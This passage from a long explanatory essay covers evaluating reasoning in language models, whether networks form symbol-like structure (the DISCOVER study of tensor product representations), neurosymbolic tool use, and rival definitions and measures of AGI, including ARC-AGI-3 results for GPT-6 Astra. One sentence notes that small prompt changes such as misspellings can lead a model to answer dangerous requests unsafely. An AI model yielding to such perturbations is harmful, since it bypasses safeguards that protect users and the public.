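- *Attach a prediction to every excuse.* Someone who blames the length of the answer should say at what length failures will begin, and drop the excuse if they begin much earlier.
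- *Require success on altered versions of the same problem.* This would have exposed GPT-4's trouble with the number 29.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the last rule to chains of statements about which things are in front of or behind others. It pairs versions of each problem and checks whether a model's answers are correct and consistent across them. On chains of 1,024 links, GPT-4.1 averaged 73.1% on individual answers but got both versions right only 56.8% of the time. On chains of four links, the figures were 98.3% and 97.0%. Results like these suggest that the model is reliable up to a certain length, which is a more useful conclusion than "can" or "can't".

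Even with such rules, people could still disagree about what a failure means. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) warn against confusing a mechanism that is sufficient for a task with one that is necessary. They found that feedback connections might not be necessary for some visual reasoning, although others had suggested they were.

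### Whether the distinction improved the arguments

Lampinen's objection to the claim that transformers handle nested sentences worse than people implied that giving the model examples would raise its score. He tested this, and the result made the claim much harder to defend.

The Apple exchange had more mixed results. Researchers quickly found a serious error in the River Crossing test and learned a good deal about where and why models make mistakes. But both sides kept their original conclusions, even as they openly corrected their errors. Lawsen first calculated that models would run out of space at about seven disks, close to where the collapse began. When commenters showed that he had misread how models write their answers, he raised the figure to 12 or 13, suggested that the models were stopping early by choice, and wrote that "the high-level conclusion remains unchanged". Shojaee and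 colleagues removed the impossible crossings and wrote that the change "does not invalidate our core findings".

Part of the remaining disagreement is about words. Some people count carrying out 255 moves without error as part of reasoning, while others consider it clerical work that a reasoner can hand over to a program. The distinction matters little to anyone deciding whether to rely on a system. If a hospital misses a patient's decline because its model mishandled the format of the records, it doesn't help to learn that the model was capable of detecting the decline.

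## Is deep learning symbolic?

Behavioural evidence alone could never settle whether networks use symbols, but researchers can now also examine and edit a network's internals. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* and found structure resembling symbols in seven large language models. Their result bears on whether a trained network acquires variables and operations on them, which is the version of the question that Marcus and Bengio debated in Montreal.

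### The argument from systematicity and productivity

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of the time were not viable models of the mind. As Griffiths and colleagues explain, they relied on two features of human thought:

- *Systematicity:* Someone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". It would be very odd to meet a person who could follow only one of them.
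- *Productivity:* People can produce and understand sentences that they have never met before, with no obvious upper limit. "It's raining" can become "She knows that it's raining", then "He believes that she knows that it's raining", and so on.

A symbolic system has both features by design. If a rule lets any noun come before or after "chase", the system can handle both "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs". If another rule lets one sentence contain another, the system can apply that rule again and again. The design of an ordinary neural network guarantees neither feature, and engineers could train one to handle "dogs chase cats" but not the reverse. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thought must use symbols, and that a network could explain thought only by implementing a symbolic system.

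Critics replied that some specialised networks were more systematic than this, and people were less so. For example, people judge whether an argument is logical partly by what they already believe about the world, and language models show the same bias.

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained standard neural networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. When the training data included "jump" only on its own, the networks nearly always failed at "jump twice", although the commands followed perfectly regular rules.

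In 2023 Lake and Baroni got much better results by changing the training to *meta-learning*, in which a network practises on many small learning problems, each with its own examples and test questions. The examples in one problem might show that "dax" means a red circle, "wif" means a green circle and "dax fep" means three red circles. The network must then work out that "wif fep" means three green circles. The meanings change from one problem to the next, so memorising them doesn't help. After this training, the network captured the variety in people's answers, including their departures from the rules, better than purely symbolic models did.

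These results answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's doubts about what networks can do, but not their point that a network's architecture doesn't guarantee systematicity. Lake and Baroni's network became more systematic because its training rewarded systematicity. Large language models may get similar practice from ordinary text, and they are certainly productive to some degree. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure found in no sentence of its training data. But small changes to a prompt can still affect a language model's answers in ways that look far from systematic. For example, a misspelling or a change in capitalisation can lead a model to give an unsafe answer to a dangerous request.

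### With symbols, without them, or nearly

There are three main accounts of how a network could behave in a rule-like way:

- *Eliminativism:* The network does without symbols. Rules may roughly describe its behaviour, but nothing inside it corresponds to them. David Rumelhart and James McClelland took this view in 1986, when they wrote, as Noema quotes them, that symbols are not "of the essence of human computation".
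- *Implementationalism:* The network behaves like a symbolic system because it has built one out of its units, as a computer builds one out of transistors. This was Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, and Marcus has defended it since the 1990s.
- *Limitivism:* The network comes close to being a symbolic system but never quite becomes one. Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, proposed this in 1988.

These accounts predict different results from changing an apparent symbol inside a network. Eliminativism predicts no orderly effect. Implementationalism predicts that the network will behave exactly as if its input had been different, and limitivism predicts that it will usually behave that way.

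Before anyone could run such tests, people could disagree even about which account a researcher was defending. In a 2015 talk, Hinton compared symbols to the aether, the substance physicists once wrongly thought light travelled through. Marcus, who was in the audience, recalled in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018) that Hinton had seemed to be suggesting how to map structured sets of symbols onto lists of numbers. To Marcus, that would mean symbols were real and implemented in a particular way, which was the opposite of what Hinton claimed.

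### How a list of numbers can record who chases whom

A network represents information as *vectors*, which are lists of numbers. Real vectors may contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the vector for "cats" is (1, 2) and the vector for "dogs" is (3, 1). The simplest way to represent a sentence is to add the vectors for its words. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same verb, so we can leave it out. The first sentence then gives (1 + 3, 2 + 1), or (4, 3). The second also gives (4, 3), so the sum doesn't record who is chasing whom. Cognitive scientists call this the *binding problem*.

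Smolensky's solution was the *tensor product representation*. It treats a structure as a set of *fillers*, such as words, each of which has a *role*, such as subject or object. The roles have vectors too. Let subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). To bind a word to a role, multiply each number in the word's vector by each number in the role's vector and arrange the results in a grid, or matrix:

- Cats as subject: top row (1 × 1, 1 × 0) = (1, 0); bottom row (2 × 1, 2 × 0) = (2, 0)
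- Dogs as object: top row (3 × 0, 3 × 1) = (0, 3); bottom row (1 × 0, 1 × 1) = (0, 1)

Then add the two grids together. The two sentences now have different representations:

| Sentence | Adding the words | Binding each word to a role, then adding |
|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (4, 3) | Top row (1, 3), bottom row (2, 1) |
| Dogs chase cats | (4, 3) | Top row (3, 1), bottom row (1, 2) |

The words are also recoverable. To find the subject of "cats chase dogs", multiply each row by the subject vector, (1, 0), and add up the results. The top row gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1, and the bottom row gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. The result is (1, 2), the vector for cats.

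This grid is easy to read because one column holds the subject and the other the object. If the roles were instead subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1), the grid for "cats chase dogs" would have a top row of (4, −2) and a bottom row of (3, 1), and neither column would match a word's vector. But multiplying each row by (½, ½) and adding the two results within each row would still give (1, 2), the vector for "cats". A network's vectors could therefore have a tidy structure even though they look like arbitrary numbers.

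### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

Smolensky offered this mathematics as a way to design networks. McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky himself, asked whether ordinary networks arrive at the same structure through training. Their method, DISCOVER, tries to imitate a network's vectors with one equation:

vector = W × (sum of filler ⊗ role) + b

The symbol ⊗ stands for binding. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result and turn the grid back into a list. The method has four steps:

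1. Decide what the fillers are, and guess what roles the network gives them.
2. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the equation's output is as close as possible to the network's own vectors.
3. Put the equation's vectors in place of the network's, and let the rest of the network carry on as usual.
4. Count how often the final output is still correct.

McCoy and colleagues began by training small networks of several designs to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. They defined a letter's role as its position counted from both ends of the list. With these roles, the equation preserved the right output for more than 97% of lists on average in every combination of design and task, and for more than 99% in all but one.

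The equation can't imitate just anything. When McCoy and colleagues gave every letter the same role, it did badly, as we would expect if the networks were keeping track of order. The same scheme worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, for which the original order doesn't matter. Defining each letter's role by its neighbours gave the equation 729 roles to adjust, compared with 21 when roles were defined by position, but it still worked less well.

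The seven language models were versions of Gemma, GPT-2, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen, OLMo and Llama. McCoy and colleagues examined the vector that each model produced for the full stop at the end of a sentence or list, because they expected that vector to summarise the preceding text. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the text from this vector. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the network made no mistakes with either the model's own vectors or the equation's approximations of them.

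This shows that the information is there, but a model might never use information it carries. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a more demanding experiment on GPT-OSS-20b, a model OpenAI released in 2025. They gave it six tasks in arithmetic, logic, Python code and English grammar. They replaced its vectors for each problem at every layer, keeping only the vectors for the fixed wording of the instructions, and let the model answer. When the roles suited the task, its average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal.

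#### Editing one part of a thought

If the equation is right, it should also be possible to change one part of a representation without changing the rest. In the earlier example, "cats chase dogs" has a top row of (1, 3) and a bottom row of (2, 1). If mice = (2, 2), subtracting the grid for dogs as object and adding the grid for mice as object gives a top row of (1, 2) and a bottom row of (2, 2), which is "cats chase mice".

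McCoy and colleagues made 31 types of edit to GPT-OSS in this way, and the model gave the intended new answer 90.3% of the time on average. In the arithmetic problem −2 + 3 × −4, they changed the 3 to an 8 inside the model, which should change its answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. They could also move a word to a new role, making the model respond to "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the economists were the polite ones.

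The edits to code are the most relevant to Marcus's bet that robust systems need variable binding. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS short programs that assigned lists of letters to the variables x and y, then applied a function to one of the variables. When the researchers edited which variable the function used, the model gave the matching output in 96 of 100 trials.

The model might still store "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated items, without a general way to combine words and roles. To test this, McCoy and colleagues hid some pairings from DISCOVER while they fitted the equation, then tested it on examples that included them. Without a general way to combine words and roles, DISCOVER could only guess which leftover item belonged in which empty place. Three leftover items have six possible arrangements, so it would guess right one time in six. For GPT-OSS, DISCOVER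 did substantially better than chance on every task except arithmetic.

### How close is close enough?

McCoy and colleagues think their results favour limitivism. The edits usually work, which counts against the view that networks don't use symbols. But they fail about one time in ten, whereas they would always work in an exact symbolic system.

The failures are weak evidence against implementationalism. An edit could fail because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or because the equation fitted the vectors imperfectly. An exact symbolic system would look approximate if researchers examined it with an approximate method.

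A more persuasive result comes from sentences with more varied grammar. The separate network reconstructed 71% of them correctly from the vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer and 96% from the equation's imitations, although it had trained only on the original vectors. The best explanation is that the originals contain a noisy version of the structure and the equation supplies a clean one. The noise could help a model combine strict rules with the looser statistical patterns of ordinary language, so it isn't necessarily a defect.

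The result is a partial match, which falls between the two outcomes that Marcus said would decide the matter. It may fit his guess in Nautilus that some parts of a generally intelligent system would map perfectly and others wouldn't map at all. Limitivism implies instead that the same parts are symbolic, but imperfectly. Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by checking whether failed edits cluster in particular parts of a network or occur throughout it.

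The study also has two limits that matter for this dispute. McCoy and colleagues used only tasks that a short conventional program could do perfectly, which is where a symbolic account is most likely to work. They also examined only representations, while Marcus's bet was about operations as well. They compare themselves to a biologist who describes a finished feather without explaining how feathers grow.

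### Why such networks still fail on new combinations

Neural networks often handle new combinations of familiar parts poorly, even though their representations seem well suited to the task. In 2020, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to turn English sentences into descriptions of their meaning. When "hedgehog" had appeared only as a subject in training, the networks often made mistakes on sentences where it was the object. Tensor product representations should make this easy, because the word and the role are both familiar and only their pairing is new.

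McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may build compositional representations only for combinations that appeared in its training data. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older program that learns a table of vectors, one for each word. These vectors seemed to support arithmetic, with king minus man plus woman coming out close to queen. Suppose man = (1, 1), woman = (1, 3), king = (5, 1) and queen = (5, 3). Then the sum is exact, because (5, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, 3) = (5, 3). But if the word "queen" had never appeared in the training text, nothing would have moved its vector to (5, 3). The table would look compositional for every word the program had learned but would have no useful vector for a new word.

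Later researchers questioned the word2vec findings, and McCoy and colleagues use the example only to show that the two things can coexist. Whether language models behave like this is still unknown. The test with hidden pairings doesn't help answer this, because McCoy and colleagues hid the pairings from DISCOVER, not from the language model, which had presumably seen such combinations during training.

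So finding symbol-like structure in a network is less reassuring to engineers than they might expect. A network can bind letters to positions in a list and still fail when a letter appears in a new position, much as Marcus's copying network failed on odd numbers.

### A settlement based on Marr's levels

A year before the DISCOVER study of language models, Griffiths and colleagues proposed a compromise based on the levels, using symbols to describe the problems that people and networks solve and neural networks to describe how they solve them.

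They had two main reasons. The first was that networks without built-in symbols now produce behaviour that once seemed to require them, so that behaviour is no longer good evidence for symbols in the mind's mechanisms. The second was that the networks learn this behaviour from text, code and mathematics, which symbolic systems generated, so explaining why a network behaves as it does still requires mentioning the symbolic system it approximates.

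The 2026 results fit the settlement's claim about problems but complicate its claim about processes. Marr put representations at the algorithmic level, and GPT-OSS's answers depend on approximately symbolic representations, so symbols have a place at that level too, at least for the tasks studied. McCoy and colleagues now write that symbols matter in the networks' internal processing as well as in their training.

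This revises the settlement without overturning it. Griffiths and colleagues had written that a symbolic account of the algorithm would need new kinds of evidence, or a better understanding of how networks implement symbolic systems. McCoy, who worked on both papers, helped provide some of that understanding. The 2025 paper was also mainly about human minds, and DISCOVER provides no direct evidence about them.

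How networks use these representations is less clear. Griffiths and colleagues describe components called induction heads, which copy an item from earlier in a text largely regardless of what the item is. This resembles the rule f(x) = x, which Marcus's network failed to learn. Induction heads also work with other components in larger circuits, such as one that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". But that circuit fails when the sentence's grammar changes slightly. A network may therefore have general-purpose components and still combine them in narrow ways.

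### When a model writes code or uses a proof checker

Many people now use language models through a *harness*, software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. The model might write a program and run it, or submit a mathematical proof to Lean, which checks it. Programming languages and proof checkers are symbolic systems, so even someone who thinks the model itself is not symbolic has to decide what to call the model and its tools together.

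Marcus calls Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines neural networks with symbolic AI. After its source code leaked in 2026, he wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the agent vindicated what he had been saying for 25 years. He pointed to a 3,167-line file that was largely one big if-then structure with 486 branch points. He also argued that symbolic AI does an important part of the work whenever a model calls code.

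By that standard, almost any AI system would qualify. Marcus himself observed in 2018 that virtually all software is built on symbols. Even GPT-2, which he used to show what a network gets wrong without symbols, needed an ordinary program to run it for each word and add that word to the text. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) call the field a "broad church". The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, a page on Henry Kautz's research, also applies the term "neurosymbolic" to giving language models formal reasoning tools.

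A more useful approach is to ask where the symbolic part is and what it does. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes several arrangements, to which proof checkers and harnesses can be added:

| Where the symbolic part is | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | AlphaGeometry | Generates mathematical problems for a network to learn from |
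| Search | AlphaGo | Explores possible moves, while a network picks the promising ones |
| Tool | Program-Aided Language model | Runs Python code that a language model has written |
| Checker | Lean | Accepts or rejects a proof |
| Harness | Claude Code | Controls what happens between one use of the model and the next |

In the last three arrangements, a model could be entirely non-symbolic inside and still be part of a system that follows rules exactly. As in the travelling salesman case, a person designed the symbolic part, so its success shows only that the network has learned to use symbols well enough to write valid code.

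#### How much the symbolic part contributes

Marcus claims that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. The leaked file shows that the symbolic part exists, but not how much it helps. Researchers could test his claim by running an older and a newer model in the same harness, then running the newer one in a much simpler harness. If most of the improvement came from the newer model, Marcus would be wrong about the cause, whatever people called the system.

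Other projects have measured how much the symbolic part contributes. Jiayuan Mao used a network to recognise objects and a symbolic program to answer questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She told Scientific American that a network alone needed 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her hybrid needed a tenth as many. With a hundredth as many, the hybrid still reached 92%. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus also cites a robot planning test in which a hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best neural model 34%. He admits that its designers built that hybrid specifically for the task, and that a general system would have to determine what each task needs on its own.

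Symbolic parts can also make a system worse. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are terrible at designing AI systems*, describes someone who asked an AI agent to build a tool to detect contradictions between stored notes. The agent spent weeks trying to translate the notes into logical statements for a solver to compare. This failed because no mechanical procedure can tell whether any two ordinary sentences mean the same thing. Asking a language model to look for contradictions would have worked. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling thinks people should include symbols only where they help, and she calls the argument over which side is right a distraction.

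Richard Sutton and LeCun object more generally. Sutton, who won the Turing Award for 2024, is known for "the bitter lesson", his argument that methods relying on computing power for search and learning eventually beat those relying on human insight. He told *Nature* in late 2025 that adding a more handcrafted symbolic element was "probably a mistake". But search is often the symbolic part of a hybrid. The best chess program, Stockfish, combines a network with a tree of possible moves, so Marcus and Sutton can both count it as a success. Their disagreement is about how much human knowledge designers should build in.

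LeCun has said that neurosymbolic approaches are "incompatible" with how networks learn. This is a reasonable worry about putting symbols inside a network, since backpropagation relies on small adjustments, which a strict rule doesn't allow. It applies much less to a symbolic tool that a network calls after training.

#### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics, where AI systems made great progress in 2026, is the hardest case to classify. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called this amazing but argued that it might not carry over to other fields. Alpöge had guided the work for months. He and Claude had also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics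 that people had built over years, and medicine and business have no similar resources.

Lean can check that a proof is correct, but something else has to produce it. How much credit Lean deserves for a result depends on how people use it. If a model writes a whole proof and Lean checks it once at the end, Lean makes the result trustworthy but doesn't help to find it. If the model repeatedly submits attempts and learns from the errors, Lean is part of the search. Lean may also have graded attempts during the model's training. Marcus raised this question in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), complaining that OpenAI had not explained which procedure produced its October results. Without that information, he wrote, they could be a step towards AGI or just a clever use of Lean.

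An earlier contest suggests that a checker isn't always essential. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that some AI entrants in the International Mathematical Olympiad wrote their answers in Lean so that a program could check them, while others used ordinary language and still did very well. This doesn't show that a model could have proved the Riemann hypothesis without Lean, since that proof runs to 250,000 pages and no person could check it unaided.

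Marcus's more important claim is about generality, and it does not depend on what "neurosymbolic" means. He predicts that AI will improve much faster where a program can check the answers than elsewhere. Both sides could test this by comparing progress in fields with and without such checkers.

### What the evidence answers, and what it leaves open

Training alone can produce representations that bind items to roles, and a model's answers can depend on them. Both bets from the Montreal debate were compatible with something like this. Designers evidently don't have to build these representations in by hand, at least when training data is plentiful. But language models learn from trillions of words, while people need roughly 10 million to 100 million, so built-in structure might still help a machine learn from as few words as a person does.

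Researchers understand the operations much less well than the representations, and they don't know why networks that bind words to roles so often fail on new pairings. They also can't easily extend the findings to the most capable systems, because DISCOVER needs access to a model's internal vectors and the companies that build those systems keep them private.

Marr's levels helped with one important part of this debate by separating the claim that symbols describe a task from the claim that a system works by using them. Griffiths and colleagues used that distinction to say what further evidence was needed. The evidence came from a method based on Smolensky's mathematics, which doesn't depend on the levels. The levels also don't determine where a system begins and ends. Someone could apply all three levels to a language model alone, then to the same model with Lean attached, and reach different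 conclusions about whether the algorithm uses symbols.

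## What counts as general intelligence

Measuring general intelligence also depends on where a system begins and ends. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same test of learning. OpenAI released the model in early September 2026, and within days two prominent executives said that AGI had arrived, but neither defined it. Whether they were right depends on the definition, and the main definitions measure different things.

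### Work, learning and breadth

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This is probably the definition that matters most to workers and governments. But test scores alone can't establish whether a system meets it, because jobs include a lot that tests leave out, and people can disagree about which work counts.

Small changes in wording also greatly change forecasts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites a survey in which experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two milestones are nearly the same, since machines that could do every task could presumably do every job.

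In 2019 the computer scientist François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills. He argued that with enough training data, developers can make a system skilled at almost any task. If two programs play a game equally well, but one learned in ten rounds and the other in ten million, a test of skill scores them equally, while Chollet's measure favours the first. His early ARC puzzles show a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded to run these tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

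A system could meet either of these definitions without meeting the other. A model that learned to do most jobs well, but only after enormous amounts of training, would meet the charter's definition and not Chollet's. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person but hadn't yet learned to do any job would meet only Chollet's.

Google DeepMind's 2023 paper "Levels of AGI" rates AI systems separately on performance and breadth. The researchers placed the leading chatbots of the time on the first level of general AI, "Emerging". They thought most earlier ideas of AGI matched the next level, "Competent", which requires a system to do at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of mental tasks. The scale lets people describe a system as partway to AGI, but somebody still has to choose which tasks to test.

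Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several kinds of definition. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on levels of capability, learning efficiency or a profile of human abilities. The result under the economic definition was inconclusive, because there was too little evidence about AI replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so someone else might get different results. But the general point that the answer depends on the definition is convincing, because work and learning speed are different things to measure.

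### Two profiles of human abilities

Two groups have tried to settle the matter with frameworks from cognitive science. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed from more than a century of test results by finding which scores rise and fall together. For example, people who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on others, so the theory groups such tasks under a broad ability. It places a single general ability above the broad ones and dozens of narrow abilities below them.

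Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities. Each is worth up to 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI. They published these scores in October 2025:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
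| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for storing memories, which means neither could reliably do things like recall the ending of a story someone had shown it the day before.

The paper's 33 authors include Marcus and Bengio. Six years after their Montreal debate, the two opponents had agreed on a definition of AGI, a way to measure it and a diagnosis of what GPT-5 lacked. This is the best evidence in the dispute that a framework from cognitive science can produce agreement. Other researchers have begun to use the framework. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), for example, takes its AI scores from the paper and condenses the ten abilities into two dimensions.

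The scores have several weaknesses, most of which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. People grade many of the tasks by hand, so two graders could reach different totals. The examples are specific to English. Equal weights are only one option, and they make speed count as much as reasoning. The scores are also out of date, since Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026.

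A deeper worry is that the theory describes how people differ from one another. A machine can be excellent at calculus but unable to remember yesterday, a combination not found in healthy adults. Performance on a group of tasks may be correlated in people but not in machines, and then a machine's score on one task is weak evidence of how well it would do on the rest.

#### Google DeepMind's version

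Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, argue that earlier tests, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their own list, which they published at Google DeepMind in March 2026, also has ten items:

- eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning
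- two that combine the others: problem solving and social cognition

The two lists overlap only partly, although both teams drew on research into human cognition. Only Hendrycks and colleagues make mathematics a main heading, and only Burnell and colleagues include attention and metacognition as main headings. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the marks, while Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten headings because it depends partly on hardware.

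Burnell and colleagues would test each faculty with private tasks that no model has seen. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report what share of those adults the system outperforms. So far they have published profiles only for three imaginary systems, because many of the tests don't exist yet. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a $200,000 contest to create tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

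The paper doesn't set a pass mark for AGI, but it discusses a system that scores above the median person on all ten faculties. Most people would fail that standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median on every one. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share would be larger, but it couldn't exceed half.

#### Whether a workaround counts

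Burnell and colleagues cite Marr for the distinction between what a system does and how it does it, and they say their taxonomy covers only the first, the computational level. This helps explain a disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues about memory. Many models make up for poor long-term memory by taking in huge amounts of text at once or by searching stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and measure how well it keeps track of information, however it does so. A model that is good at searching stored documents could therefore do badly on Hendrycks and colleagues' memory test but well on Burnell and colleagues' test.

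Both teams make claims about what systems can do and about how they do it. Burnell and colleagues consider how a system gets its answer when they write that automatic pattern matching wouldn't usually count as reasoning, and that a system which looks up historical events online shows that it can search, not that it can remember. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the workarounds are inefficient and break down on tasks that take days or weeks. Researchers can test this claim about what systems can do without agreeing on what memory is.

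### How the average decides the verdict

Even people who accept the same ten scores can disagree about how to combine them. Suppose a system scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root:

arithmetic mean = (9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90

geometric mean = (100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0

A system that scores 100% on nine equally weighted abilities and 0% on a tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90% but a geometric mean of 0%. The arithmetic mean lets strengths make up for a weakness. The geometric mean doesn't, but it is very sensitive to small changes near zero. If the weak ability improves from 0% to 1%, the geometric mean jumps from 0% to 63%, while the arithmetic mean rises only from 90% to 90.1%.

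Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied a family of averages to the published profiles. Each raises the scores to a power p, takes their mean, and then reverses the power:

score = (mean of sᵖ)^(1/p)

Here s is the score for each ability. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and lower values of p give weak abilities even more weight. Fourati's final measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1.

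| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over p from −1 to 1 | 7 | 24 |

Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is a point higher than the total in the table of abilities. GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, because it scored zero for storing memories, but Fourati got 16 by replacing zeros with one millionth of full marks. The result depends largely on the size of that replacement. One hundredth of full marks would have given GPT-5 about 39, and one trillionth about 4. Fourati also imagined a model that matched GPT-5 except for a score of 30% on storing memories. Its arithmetic mean would be only 3 points higher, but its geometric mean would be about 55.

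Fourati supports the final measure by noting that it comes close to the models' scores on difficult benchmarks. GPT-5 gets 24 on the measure, near the 18% its best version scored on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4 gets 7, near its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This evidence is weak because it covers only two models and uses a different benchmark for each.

Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that a system scoring 90% overall but 0% for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommended publishing the whole profile alongside the total. They and Fourati therefore agree about the abilities and the danger of hiding a weakness, but differ over how far a strength can compensate for one. The sensible answer depends on the job. No single average suits both a translator, who can do good work without remembering yesterday's documents, and an assistant running a six-month project, who can't.

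### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

Before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing". According to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he added that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". In an interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, test or threshold.

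Both had a commercial interest in the claim. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. Their interest doesn't make them wrong, but it is a good reason to ask what evidence they had.

#### What ARC-AGI-3 measured

One piece of evidence was the 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 reported near the top of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them.

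With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The other harness, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on the reasoning effort the testers allowed. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, and its best run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

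The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower score as the one the benchmark supports. Its headline is overstated, because the adapter preserved the model's own reasoning. People also keep their train of thought from one move to the next, so the adapter arguably allows a fairer comparison with them. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, since every model gets the same interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it, and now publishes both results. The Next Web's complaint about OpenAI's other figures is stronger. Some of them changed after publication, including Astra's reported hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back.

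Chollet's definition concerns efficiency, so the number of actions matters as well as the score. On 96% of levels, Astra with the adapter needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in efficiency, but reported that they hadn't.

ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize had warned when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so nobody can fairly accuse it of changing its standard because of this result. But it did not say what result would have been enough. Its definition of AGI covers *any* skill a person can learn, and no finite set of games can establish that a system meets it.

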